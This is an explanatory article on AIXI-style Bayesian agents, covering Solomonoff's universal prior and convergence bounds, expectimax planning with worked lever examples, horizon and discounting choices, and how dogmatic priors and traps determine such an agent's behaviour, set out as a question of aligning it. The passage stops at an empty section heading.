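# AIXI-style Bayesian agents and the problem of aligning them

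## What is a Bayesian agent made of a predictor and a chooser of actions?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It has a Bayesian predictor and a rule for choosing actions. The predictor weighs every hypothesis a computer program can express and forecasts what the agent will observe next, and the rule chooses actions for their predicted effects. We can call the predictor the inductor and the rule the intervener, so the whole is an "inductor-intervener", or AIXI-style agent. Nobody can build AIXI because no computer can carry out the calculation that defines it. Researchers study it because its definition is exact enough to prove theorems about, including theorems about what such an agent would do given its goal.

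The predictor is the older half of the agent. Ray Solomonoff published its theory in 1964 and the first proof of how well it predicts in 1978. Hutter combined the predictor with decision theory in a 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, whose abstract lists uncomputability as the resulting agent's major drawback. Hutter published the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* in 2005 and a textbook with David Quarel and Elliot Catt, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024.

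### Forecasting rain and watering a field

A farmer hears that the chance of rain tomorrow is 90%. That alone is not enough to decide whether to water the seedlings tonight. Suppose watering costs 1 unit of money, and a dry day without watering kills seedlings worth 50. Not watering then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than the cost of watering, so the farmer should water even though it will probably rain.

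*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) makes the same point with a medical test that puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10%. Missing a cancer has a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 0.01. Treating the patient therefore has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, against 0.1 for doing nothing (the article prints 0.01, an error that doesn't change which action is better). Choosing an action requires a good forecast and a separate specification of the costs and benefits.

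The two halves also differ in that a forecast doesn't change the weather, but watering changes the field, and so changes what the farmer will see tomorrow. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models this as a loop. At each step the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, computed from the inductor's forecasts.

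### Learning by reweighting hypotheses

A Bayesian predictor starts with a set of hypotheses. Each one assigns a probability to every sequence of observations that might occur, and each has a prior weight, a number that stands for how plausible it is before any data come in. To forecast, the predictor takes the weighted sum of what all the hypotheses imply. This sum is the mixture, and the usual symbol for it is the Greek letter ξ (xi):

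ξ(x) = sum over all hypotheses ν of w(ν) · ν(x)

Here x is a sequence of observations, w(ν) is the prior weight of hypothesis ν, and ν(x) is the probability of x if ν is true. The predictor learns only by Bayes' rule. When data arrive, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data, then divides by the total so that the weights again sum to one. Hypotheses that gave the data a high probability gain weight, and the others lose it.

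As Rathmanner and Hutter stress, the predictor can make good predictions without identifying the true hypothesis, because the mixture's forecasts approach the true ones anyway. But the true hypothesis must be in the set, and a setting where it is gets called realizable. A hypothesis that the designer leaves out has weight zero, and no amount of evidence can raise that weight.

A small set of candidates may leave out the true one, but a large set spreads the same total weight over more candidates, so the true one gets less and the agent learns more slowly.

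### Taking every computable hypothesis

Solomonoff included every computable hypothesis, meaning every one whose probabilities some program can calculate, and gave the simpler ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter present this as a reconciliation of Epicurus's maxim, to keep every theory consistent with the data, with William of Occam's, to prefer the simplest. Epicurus's rule is not enough by itself. A watch that shows 1 pm is consistent with the time being 1 pm, but also with the time being 3 pm and the watch running two hours slow, or 10 am and a friend having set it forward. Someone who held all of these equally plausible would have no use for a watch. Solomonoff's weighting favors the simpler theories, so it requires a measure of simplicity.

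The measure is program length. Fix one universal computer, that is, one able to run any program (in the theory, a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory). The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this computer output x. One thousand 9s in a row have low complexity, since a short loop prints them. A thousand random digits have high complexity, because the shortest program has to spell them out. Similarly, K(ν) for a hypothesis ν is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. (K depends on which programming language one fixes, though switching between two languages shifts it by at most a constant.)

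The universal prior then gives each hypothesis the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

so that every extra bit of program halves the weight. Provided that no valid program is the beginning of another, which the theory arranges, these weights add up to at most one.

For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses about the weather, whose shortest programs are 3 bits and 5 bits long (real ones would be far longer). Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. The 3-bit hypothesis gives a 1/4 chance of rain every day, and the 5-bit hypothesis gives 3/4. The mixture's first forecast for the chance of rain is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. If it rains, the new weights are 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57 and 0.2 × 0.75 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43.

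| Wet days so far | Weight of 3-bit hypothesis | Weight of 5-bit hypothesis | Forecast of rain tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The shorter, 3-bit program starts with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Each wet day multiplies the odds for the longer program by three, so the shorter one is still ahead after one wet day, at 4 to 3, but behind after two, at 4 to 9. If the shorter program had ruled out rain altogether, the first wet day would have cut its weight to zero permanently.

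Solomonoff's own definition looks quite different. It feeds the universal computer random bits, each set by a fair coin toss, and defines M(x) as the probability that the output begins with x. This procedure has no built-in preference for simplicity, but short programs come up more often, because a 3-bit program begins one in eight random bit strings and a 5-bit program only one in 32. Rathmanner and Hutter report that M and the mixture under the universal prior agree up to a multiplicative constant. They read this as a justification of Occam's razor, since one starts out indifferent between strings of bits and ends up favouring simple explanations. How much this justifies is debatable, because the indifference is relative to the choice of computer.

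M is a semimeasure, which means that the probabilities it assigns to x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 can add up to less than the probability of x. In an ordinary probability distribution over binary sequences, they add up to exactly the probability of x. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* explains that M's probabilities fall short because some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. Rescaling corrects the shortfall. If M(x) is 0.10, M(x0) is 0.06 and M(x1) is 0.03, dividing the last two by their sum, 0.09, gives forecasts of 2/3 and 1/3 for the next bit.

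### How well the inductor predicts

The main result about the inductor is Solomonoff's convergence theorem of 1978. Suppose that a computable distribution μ generates a sequence of 0s and 1s. At each step, take the difference between the inductor's probability for the next bit and the true probability under μ, and square it. Then add up the expected values of these squares over all steps, without end. Hutter gives the bound, up to an additive constant, as

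total expected squared error ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ)

The proof starts from the fact that the mixture contains μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so it gives any sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its true probability. The logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2, however long the sequence is. That logarithm is a sum of one term per step, and the expected value of each term is the relative entropy, a standard nonnegative measure of the distance between two forecasts. For binary forecasts, the relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between them, so the expected squared errors, summed over all time, are at most half of K(μ) · ln 2.

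Because the sum of the squared errors is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the inductor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. If the shortest program for μ is 100 bits long, the expected sum is at most about 35, ignoring the constant. Each step on which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps over an infinite future is at most about 3,500. For a deterministic sequence such as the binary digits of π, the inductor eventually assigns a probability close to one to each correct next digit.

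The theorem does not determine when the bad steps occur. Rathmanner and Hutter note that after n 1s in a row, the inductor's probability for a 0 is roughly 2^(−K(n)), and K(n) dips whenever n is a simple number. The inductor therefore assigns a higher probability to a 0 after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny. A finite total squared error also does not imply a finite number of wrong guesses. Hutter points out that Solomonoff's bound allows an inductor's chance of error at step n to fall like 1/n, in which case it would make infinitely many errors even where a predictor that knew μ would make finitely many. Hutter's own bounds rule this out, because they guarantee that Solomonoff's predictor makes a finite expected number of errors whenever a predictor that knows μ does. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends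 the results from two symbols to any finite alphabet.

All of this requires a realizable setting. If μ is missing from the mixture, the first line of the proof fails, and the rest depends on it. When the mixture includes every computable hypothesis, the only requirement is that some computable distribution generates the data. Rathmanner and Hutter call this a very weak assumption, because every model in science consists of precise rules that a computer could follow, given a source of random bits for quantum events. That seems fair for physics. But the size of K(μ) matters too, not just whether it is finite. If the shortest description of the agent's surroundings took a billion bits, the bound on the total squared error would be about 350 million, which is too loose to guarantee a good forecast this year.

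### Why study a predictor that no computer can run

Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs ever print something that begins with x. Some programs keep running without printing anything, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A computer can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add each program's weight to a running total once it has printed x. The total rises towards M(x), but there is no way to tell how far it still has to go. A forecast is a ratio of two such totals, so the estimates can rise or fall before they settle.

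No computable predictor can match Solomonoff's guarantee on all computable sequences. For any such predictor, one can write a program that runs it at every step and prints whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the next bit in it a probability above one half.

Rathmanner and Hutter defend the ideal as a gold standard and suggest that any useful method of induction approximates it. This is an unproven opinion, and how closely practical systems resemble the ideal is a separate question. Hutter also has an argument about definitions, which I think most readers will find better.

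Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver has to solve. AIXI is a proposal for such a statement, covering any task. The idealization also helps with questions about an agent's goals, because if an agent with the best possible predictor still does harm, the fault must lie in its goal, its prior or the way it connects to the world.

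Decision theory gives the best action for an agent that knows the true environment. Hutter turned the predictor into an agent by replacing the true environment in that calculation with the mixture, and conditioning each forecast on the agent's actions. The convergence result still holds, but only for the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes. A farmer who waters every night will get very good at forecasting how a watered field does, but may never find out how a dry one would do. Hutter therefore notes that convergence of the forecasts is not enough to show that AIXI comes to act as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

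## How does AIXI choose its actions?

Before each step, AIXI considers every action it could take, every percept that might follow, every action it could take after that, and so on to the end of its planning period. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward.

### The cycle of action and percept

Hutter describes the agent and the environment as two programs that write to each other. In step k the agent writes an action, aₖ, and the environment reads it and writes back a percept, eₖ, which includes the reward rₖ and cannot depend on later actions. Each program computes on a private tape that the other cannot read. The agent therefore gets information about the environment only through percepts, and the environment receives only the agent's actions.

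Without the reward, the agent and environment programs would have the same role. Hutter gives a reward only to the agent because people will be the environment it communicates with, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good, not the other way round.

The agent plans from its complete history. Many methods for learning from rewards assume that the latest state of the environment contains everything that matters for the future, and they rely on visiting the same states many times. Hutter considers an agent that receives video images and whose life is far too short to see every possible image. Since he treats the entire history as the state, no state ever occurs twice. The agent can apply what it learned earlier to new situations only through the programs that fit its history.

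### Planning when the environment is known

Suppose the agent knows the true environment, μ, and will run for m steps. Write V(h) for the highest expected sum of rewards that the agent can still collect after history h. After step m there is nothing left to collect, so V is zero. For every earlier history,

V(h) = max over actions a of Σ over percepts e of μ(e | h, a) · [r + V(h, a, e)]

where μ(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after history h and action a, and r is the reward in that percept. The agent works out V for the last step, uses the results for the step before, and so on back to the present. Each maximum stands for a choice the agent will make. Each sum is an average over percepts, which the agent cannot choose. Chess programs search a similar tree, but with the opponent's best replies where this one has averages. Computer scientists call the version with averages expectimax.

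V needs to cover all the remaining rewards. In a series of chess games, a winning move might earn a reward of 1 and every other move 0. An agent that maximized only its next reward would then have no reason to prefer one move to another until it could win immediately. Adding a piece count to the reward would not help much, since, as Hutter remarks, an agent that looks only one step ahead would still play very bad chess.

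At the start, the agent could also choose the complete policy with the highest expected total reward and follow it to the end. If the final step m is fixed, this produces the same actions as replanning at every step.

### The AIXI equation

AIXI does this calculation with the inductor's mixture in place of μ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, which in the notation used here is

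aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The parentheses after each "max" and "Σ" contain what it ranges over, and "argmax" means the action that achieves the maximum. The line is easiest to read from right to left.

U is the universal computer, and q is a program for it. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the sequence of percepts that q outputs when given those actions as input. The last sum includes every program whose output matches e₁…eₘ. In that sequence, the percepts before step k have already happened, and the rest are one possible future. The sum excludes programs that would have produced a different past, so AIXI learns from each percept by eliminating the programs that would have output something else.

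Each remaining program q has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. This is the coin-tossing form of the universal prior. Each program is deterministic, but the sum also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones, one for each way the random events could turn out. Calculating the probability of a future given the past requires dividing by the total weight of the programs that fit the past. Hutter omits this division because it scales every action's value by the same factor and so cannot change which action is best.

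The bracket [rₖ + … + rₘ] is the total reward in the imagined future, and the maxima and sums to its left form the planning tree. They alternate in the order in which the agent will act and receive percepts. The maximum over aₖ₊₁ comes after the sum over eₖ because the agent will have received eₖ by the time it chooses aₖ₊₁, and can choose differently for each value of eₖ. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) describes AIXI as picking its next action on the assumption that its future selves will keep updating and maximizing in the same way until the horizon.

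Hutter assumes finite sets of actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a finite m, so that the maxima and averages exist without further conditions.

### An example with two levers

An agent has two levers and two hypotheses about them. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5 under both. The right lever always gives 0 under hypothesis A, which has weight 0.8, and always gives 1 under hypothesis B, which has weight 0.2. The agent can learn which hypothesis is true only by pulling the right lever, and one pull is enough.

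The right lever's expected payout is 0.2, so an agent with a single step should pull left. Over m steps, always pulling left yields 0.5m. Suppose instead the agent tries the right lever first. If A is true, it gets 0 and then pulls left for the other m − 1 steps. If B is true, it gets 1 and keeps pulling right, for a total of m. The expected total is

0.8 · 0.5(m − 1) + 0.2 · m = 0.6m − 0.4

which is more than 0.5m only when m is greater than 4.

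| Steps (m) | Always left | Right once, then the better lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

The gain from exploring comes entirely from the alternation of maxima and sums. An agent that had to choose all its actions in advance would never try the right lever, however long it ran, because a list with j pulls on the right has an expected total of 0.2j + 0.5(m − j), which is highest when j is zero. An agent that was going to learn the true hypothesis before its first pull could expect 0.6m. AIXI expects 0.6m − 0.4, and the difference is the expected loss from the test, which has a 0.8 chance of giving up 0.5.

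AIXI explores when, by its own weights, it expects to gain more reward than it gives up. The equation contains no separate bonus for curiosity. If B has weight w, the same algebra shows that trying the right lever raises expected reward only when m is greater than (1 − w)/w, the odds against B. Here the odds are 4 to 1. If these were the only two hypotheses and B's program were 20 bits longer than A's, the odds would be about a million to one, and the agent would need more than a million steps ahead of it before a single test was worth risking half a unit of reward. With fewer steps left, it would pull left every time. Since both hypotheses predict 0.5 for the left lever, their weights would never change, and the agent would never find out that B was true.

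### How far ahead the agent looks

Hutter considers the horizon m the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. If the designers know how long the agent will run, they can set m to that length. They usually don't know, because how long people keep an agent running depends on how well it works.

A common alternative is to give later rewards less weight. With geometric discounting, the agent multiplies the reward at step k by γ^k, where γ is a number below 1 that can be read as the chance of surviving each step. In the lever example, always pulling left is then worth 0.5/(1 − γ), counted from the first pull, and testing the right lever first is worth (0.2 + 0.4γ)/(1 − γ). Testing is better when γ is above 0.75. The usual measure of how far such an agent looks ahead is 1/(1 − γ), which is 4 steps at γ = 0.75, the same threshold as before. Discounting therefore still requires choosing a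 number. Hutter remarks that every damping of future rewards introduces some time scale.

Hutter also considers horizons that grow with the agent's age. If the reward at step k is weighted in proportion to k^(−α), for some fixed α, the agent's horizon is proportional to its age. Hutter thinks people do something like this, since at age k they rarely plan for more than about another k years. He favours a "universal" discount of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the step number. With this discount, the horizon grows faster than any computable function.

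Letting m go to infinity without a discount can produce absurd behaviour. In Hutter's example, an agent earns nothing on working days and 1 on each day of holiday, and s days of uninterrupted work entitle it to s² days off. If its life lasts 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would earn only about 73. As the agent's life gets longer, the best time to stop working gets later, and in the infinite limit the agent works forever and earns nothing. The problem comes from the horizon rather than from learning, since an agent that knew the environment perfectly would do the same.

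*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an even simpler case. An agent has a button that gives a reward only on the first press, and the reward at step t is 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, so without a discount no policy is optimal. The optimal policy is to press at step m if the agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps, or at step 4 if it has a discount of γ = 0.9. But an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead, say ten, never presses, because at every step it plans to press ten steps later.

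### Why actions are not evidence

In the AIXI equation, the actions are inputs to the environment programs, so the programs don't have to predict them and the mixture assigns them no probability. Wyeth and Hutter use a double bar to write this, with ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) as the probability that environment ν produces these percepts if the agent takes these actions. This probability is a product with one factor for each percept and none for the actions, so the agent reweights its hypotheses only when a percept arrives. In the lever example, B's weight stays at 0.2 when the agent pulls the right lever, then changes to 1 or 0 when the agent sees the payout.

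AIXI treats all its own actions as interventions, so it doesn't take its choice of action as evidence about its environment. In statistics, an intervention sets a variable from outside and is written do(a). For example, a barometer needle at "rain" is evidence of rain, but not if you pushed it there yourself.

One could instead build the inductor to predict the whole history, including actions. Hutter mentions this as the only alternative definition of the agent that he had not been able to rule out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how such a predictor can go wrong when it starts to act.

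In the example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement has probability 1/2. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor learns from records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but it doesn't see what the expert was told. It forecasts well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the predictor correctly predicts the prize with certainty, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

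Suppose the predictor now chooses a box by imitating the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. In all its records, the box that was opened held the prize. If it treats its own choice as one more piece of data, it again concludes that the prize must be in box 1. It would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that one, but the true chance of a prize is 1/2 either way. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

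With θ for the location of the prize, a for the action and o for the outcome, the two ways of updating are, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one,

treating the action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

treating it as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if the prize were at θ. That factor belongs in the calculation when the expert made the choice. When the predictor chose at random, the choice does not depend on θ, so the factor should be left out. Without it, the predictor still gives each location a probability of 1/2 after choosing, and learns where the prize is only when it sees what is in the box.

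More experience does not necessarily correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also simulated twenty rounds of choosing among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The predictor imitates an expert who picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The paper shows three runs for each way of updating. When the predictor treated its own past actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, once pulling the same bad arm in 19 of the 20 rounds. When it treated them as interventions, it mostly pulled the best arm by the end of all three runs.

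Six runs are more an illustration than a test, but the arithmetic shows why the predictor got stuck. Choosing an arm multiplies the predictor's odds that it is the best one, compared with any other given arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A pull that gives no reward multiplies those odds by only 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so they still double after the predictor chooses an arm and gets nothing.

Ortega and colleagues see the same problem in language models, which generate text and then condition on it. In their example, a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. It does this because its first statement is still in the record, and it treats that statement as if someone who knew the menu had written it. According to *Shaking the foundations*, the two ways of updating agree if the observations reveal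 whatever the expert knew, and in many domains the observations are rich enough for the difference to be small. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) is more pessimistic, and argues that being able to predict a capable expert does not, in most cases, make a model a comparably capable agent.

Updating correctly also requires knowing what causes what. If someone put the prize into whichever box the agent had chosen, the choice would determine where the prize was. AIXI's definition assumes that its actions share no hidden causes with the world, so AIXI doesn't have to work out whether they do. That assumption is open to challenge. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions, and argue that an agent's choice can be good evidence about what similar agents will do. Causal and evidential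 decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should act on that evidence, and the dispute becomes pressing when the agent is part of the world it models.

### The parts a designer can set

Once AIXI's designers have fixed five quantities, the equation determines what the agent does after every possible history, apart from ties. Aligning an AIXI-style agent means setting these quantities so that it does what its designers intend.

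- The prior is the set of hypotheses and their starting weights. In AIXI it follows from the choice of universal computer U, but a designer could use a smaller set of hypotheses or other weights. In the lever example, raising B's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the test worthwhile for any life longer than one step.
- The goal is whatever stands in the place of the bracket [rₖ + … + rₘ]. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores whole histories. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to the score. The button that pays 1 − 1/t fails this condition when there is no discount.
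- The horizon is the final step m or a discount.
- The action and percept channels determine what the agent can do, what it can observe and where its reward comes from. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. Its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs, its observations come from a camera and a microphone, and its reward combines the condition of its battery and body with rewards and punishments from a teacher.
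- The decision rule turns forecasts and a goal into an action. AIXI maximizes expected value and treats its actions as interventions. An agent could instead draw one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and do what would be best if it were true, a method known as Thompson sampling. With two levers, such an agent would pull right on its first step with probability 0.2, however long it had to live. Wyeth and Hutter also study a pessimistic rule. Where the hypotheses leave some probability unassigned, as a semimeasure does, the agent assumes the worst outcome.

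These settings interact, so a designer can't judge one without the others. A lever-pulling agent with five steps to go will test the right lever if B's weight is 0.2, but not if B's weight is 0.1. Inferring the settings from behaviour is also hard. An agent that never touches the right lever may have a short horizon, a low weight on B, or a goal that counts the left lever's payout double.

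## How good are AIXI's decisions, and how much do they depend on its prior?

AIXI's decisions are the best possible on average when environments are weighted by its own prior. Guarantees that don't depend on the prior are either trivial or false for AIXI. With an unlucky prior, AIXI can repeat a poor action forever while predicting its results perfectly.

### What "optimal" can mean

By definition, AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning no policy has a higher expected total reward under the mixture ξ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that Bayes-optimality doesn't mean AIXI earns the highest reward in every individual environment.

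Shane Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a game in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" In each of the first twelve rounds, answering "Yes" gets you the note, so "Yes" is clearly the sensible answer in the thirteenth. But anyone who answers "Yes" in that round is shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer "No" and survive. Whether an answer is Bayes-optimal depends on what the player had reason to expect.

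Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proves that AIXI has two further properties. The first is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI maximizes a weighted average of expected reward over all environments, and every weight is positive, so a policy that did better somewhere and worse nowhere would have a higher average, which is impossible. The second, which Hutter calls balanced Pareto optimality, follows from the same argument and limits how much a rival policy can gain. If the rival does worse than AIXI by 0.1 in an environment with weight 1/8, and no worse anywhere else, it can do better by at most 0.4 in an environment with weight 1/32.

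A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per step approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Some classes have no such policy. Hutter proved that if a class has one, the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class is also self-optimizing. Call the gap between a policy's average reward and the best possible its shortfall. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest weighted average shortfall of all policies, so its shortfall in environment ν, times the weight w(ν), is no larger than the weighted average shortfall of the self-optimizing policy. That average goes to zero as the agent's lifetime grows, so the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in ν must also go to zero. The theorem covers ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other and so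 can recover from every mistake.

Legg and Hutter combined performance in all environments into one score, which they proposed as a definition of machine intelligence. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

where V(μ, π) is the expected total reward of π in μ, and the sum includes only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. AIXI gets the highest possible score. This is no coincidence, as *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges, because the measure comes from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. The score is also uncomputable, since K is.

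### A lever that might end all reward

The two-lever agent from the last section shows how much an agent's decisions can depend on its prior. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives 0 under hypothesis A (weight 0.8) and 1 under hypothesis B (weight 0.2). We now add a hypothesis C, with weight h, under which pulling the right lever even once permanently ends all reward. A and B share the remaining weight, 1 − h, in the same 4:1 ratio.

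Always pulling left still yields 0.5m over m steps. Testing the right lever first yields nothing under C and an average of 0.6m − 0.4 under the other two, so its expected total is

(1 − h) · (0.6m − 0.4)

| Weight of C (h) | Steps needed for the test to be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 4 |
| 0.10 | more than 9 |
| 0.15 | more than 34 |
| 0.16 | more than 84 |
| 1/6 or more | no number is enough |

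However long the agent lives, the test is worth less than 0.6(1 − h) per step, which exceeds 0.5 only when h is below 1/6. An agent with h at 1/6 or more therefore never pulls the right lever, and, as before, pulling the left lever can't correct it. If B is true, the agent forever gets half the reward it could have had, even though its forecasts are never wrong.

The prior can also lead the agent to take dangerous risks. With h = 0.1 and 100 steps to go, testing the right lever has an expected total of 53.6, against 50 for always pulling left. So the agent pulls the right lever, accepting a 10% chance of losing everything for an expected gain of 3.6.

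Hypothesis C contains a trap, a situation in which the agent can never recover the value it has lost. Because of traps, some classes of environments have no self-optimizing policy. To do well under B, an agent has to pull the right lever, and to do well under C it must never pull it, but B and C make identical predictions until the agent pulls it. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, and so every pair like B and C, which means Hutter's theorem doesn't apply to AIXI. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) notes that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior.

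An agent may also stop exploring when there are no traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward and 1/4 to its giving one from the start, and spreads the rest over later starting steps. Its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, on a scale where always taking the first action is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that this action will ever give a reward is only 1/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again, even if the action would have given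 a reward from step 101.

### Dogmatic priors

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to construct a threat like hypothesis C for any computable policy π. It defines an environment ν that produces percepts exactly as the ordinary mixture ξ predicts them while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior puts a weight of 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is small. It is still a universal prior because it gives every computable environment some weight.

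While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no evidence can change their relative weights. After rescaling, these are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its expected discounted average reward. Departing from π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π has the same value under both, so AIXI follows π as long as that value stays above ε. With ε = 0.01, AIXI is about 99% certain that any departure would end all reward, and it will follow π, whatever policy π is, as long as its expected value stays above 1% of the maximum.

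Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It can keep AIXI on any lever with a nonzero expected payout. If the task is to predict bits and π gets only every third one right, AIXI with the matching prior does no better, which is worse than tossing a coin. So with some universal priors, AIXI doesn't converge to optimal performance in problems with several levers. *Universal Intelligence* had listed these problems among its examples when it claimed that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can.

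The result is even stronger for an agent with a fixed lifetime, because every policy is then the only optimal one under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which all policies are equally good. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and lives for m steps. The universal computer behind this prior uses the first m bits of each program as a mask, and swaps the agent's action for the other one wherever the mask has a 1. All masks have the same weight, so the agent's actions don't affect the percepts it expects on average.

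Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish these agents from better ones, because every policy, even one that never does anything, is Pareto optimal when the class includes all computable environments. Suppose another policy did at least as well as policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and reward 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption.

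The Legg-Hutter score does distinguish between policies, but the ranking depends on the universal computer used to measure the complexity of environments. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score is defined with a different computer. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum for some choice of computer. Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and objective, and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence only relative to a choice of universal computer.

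### Why the choice of computer matters more for action than for prediction

The choice of universal computer usually has little effect on the inductor because, by the invariance theorem, switching from one to another changes Kolmogorov complexities by at most a constant. The constant is the length of a program that translates between the two computers.

The translators between a dogmatic computer and the original one can be short. The dogmatic computer for ε = 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for the original. A translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the original computer, π and ε, so it is short if π is a simple policy such as doing nothing. For a predictor, 7 extra bits of complexity would raise Solomonoff's bound on the total expected squared error over an infinite future by about 2.4. But for AIXI, the change of computer can determine whether it ever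 departs from π.

The reason is that a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only what follows the actions it takes. So a false hypothesis about actions the agent never takes can keep its weight forever.

A fair objection is that nobody would choose a dogmatic computer by accident. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and hope the examples will help in the search for a natural one. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". We could require short translators to and from some reference computer, but we would still have to choose the reference. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he was looking for doesn't exist.

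### Exploring until something goes wrong

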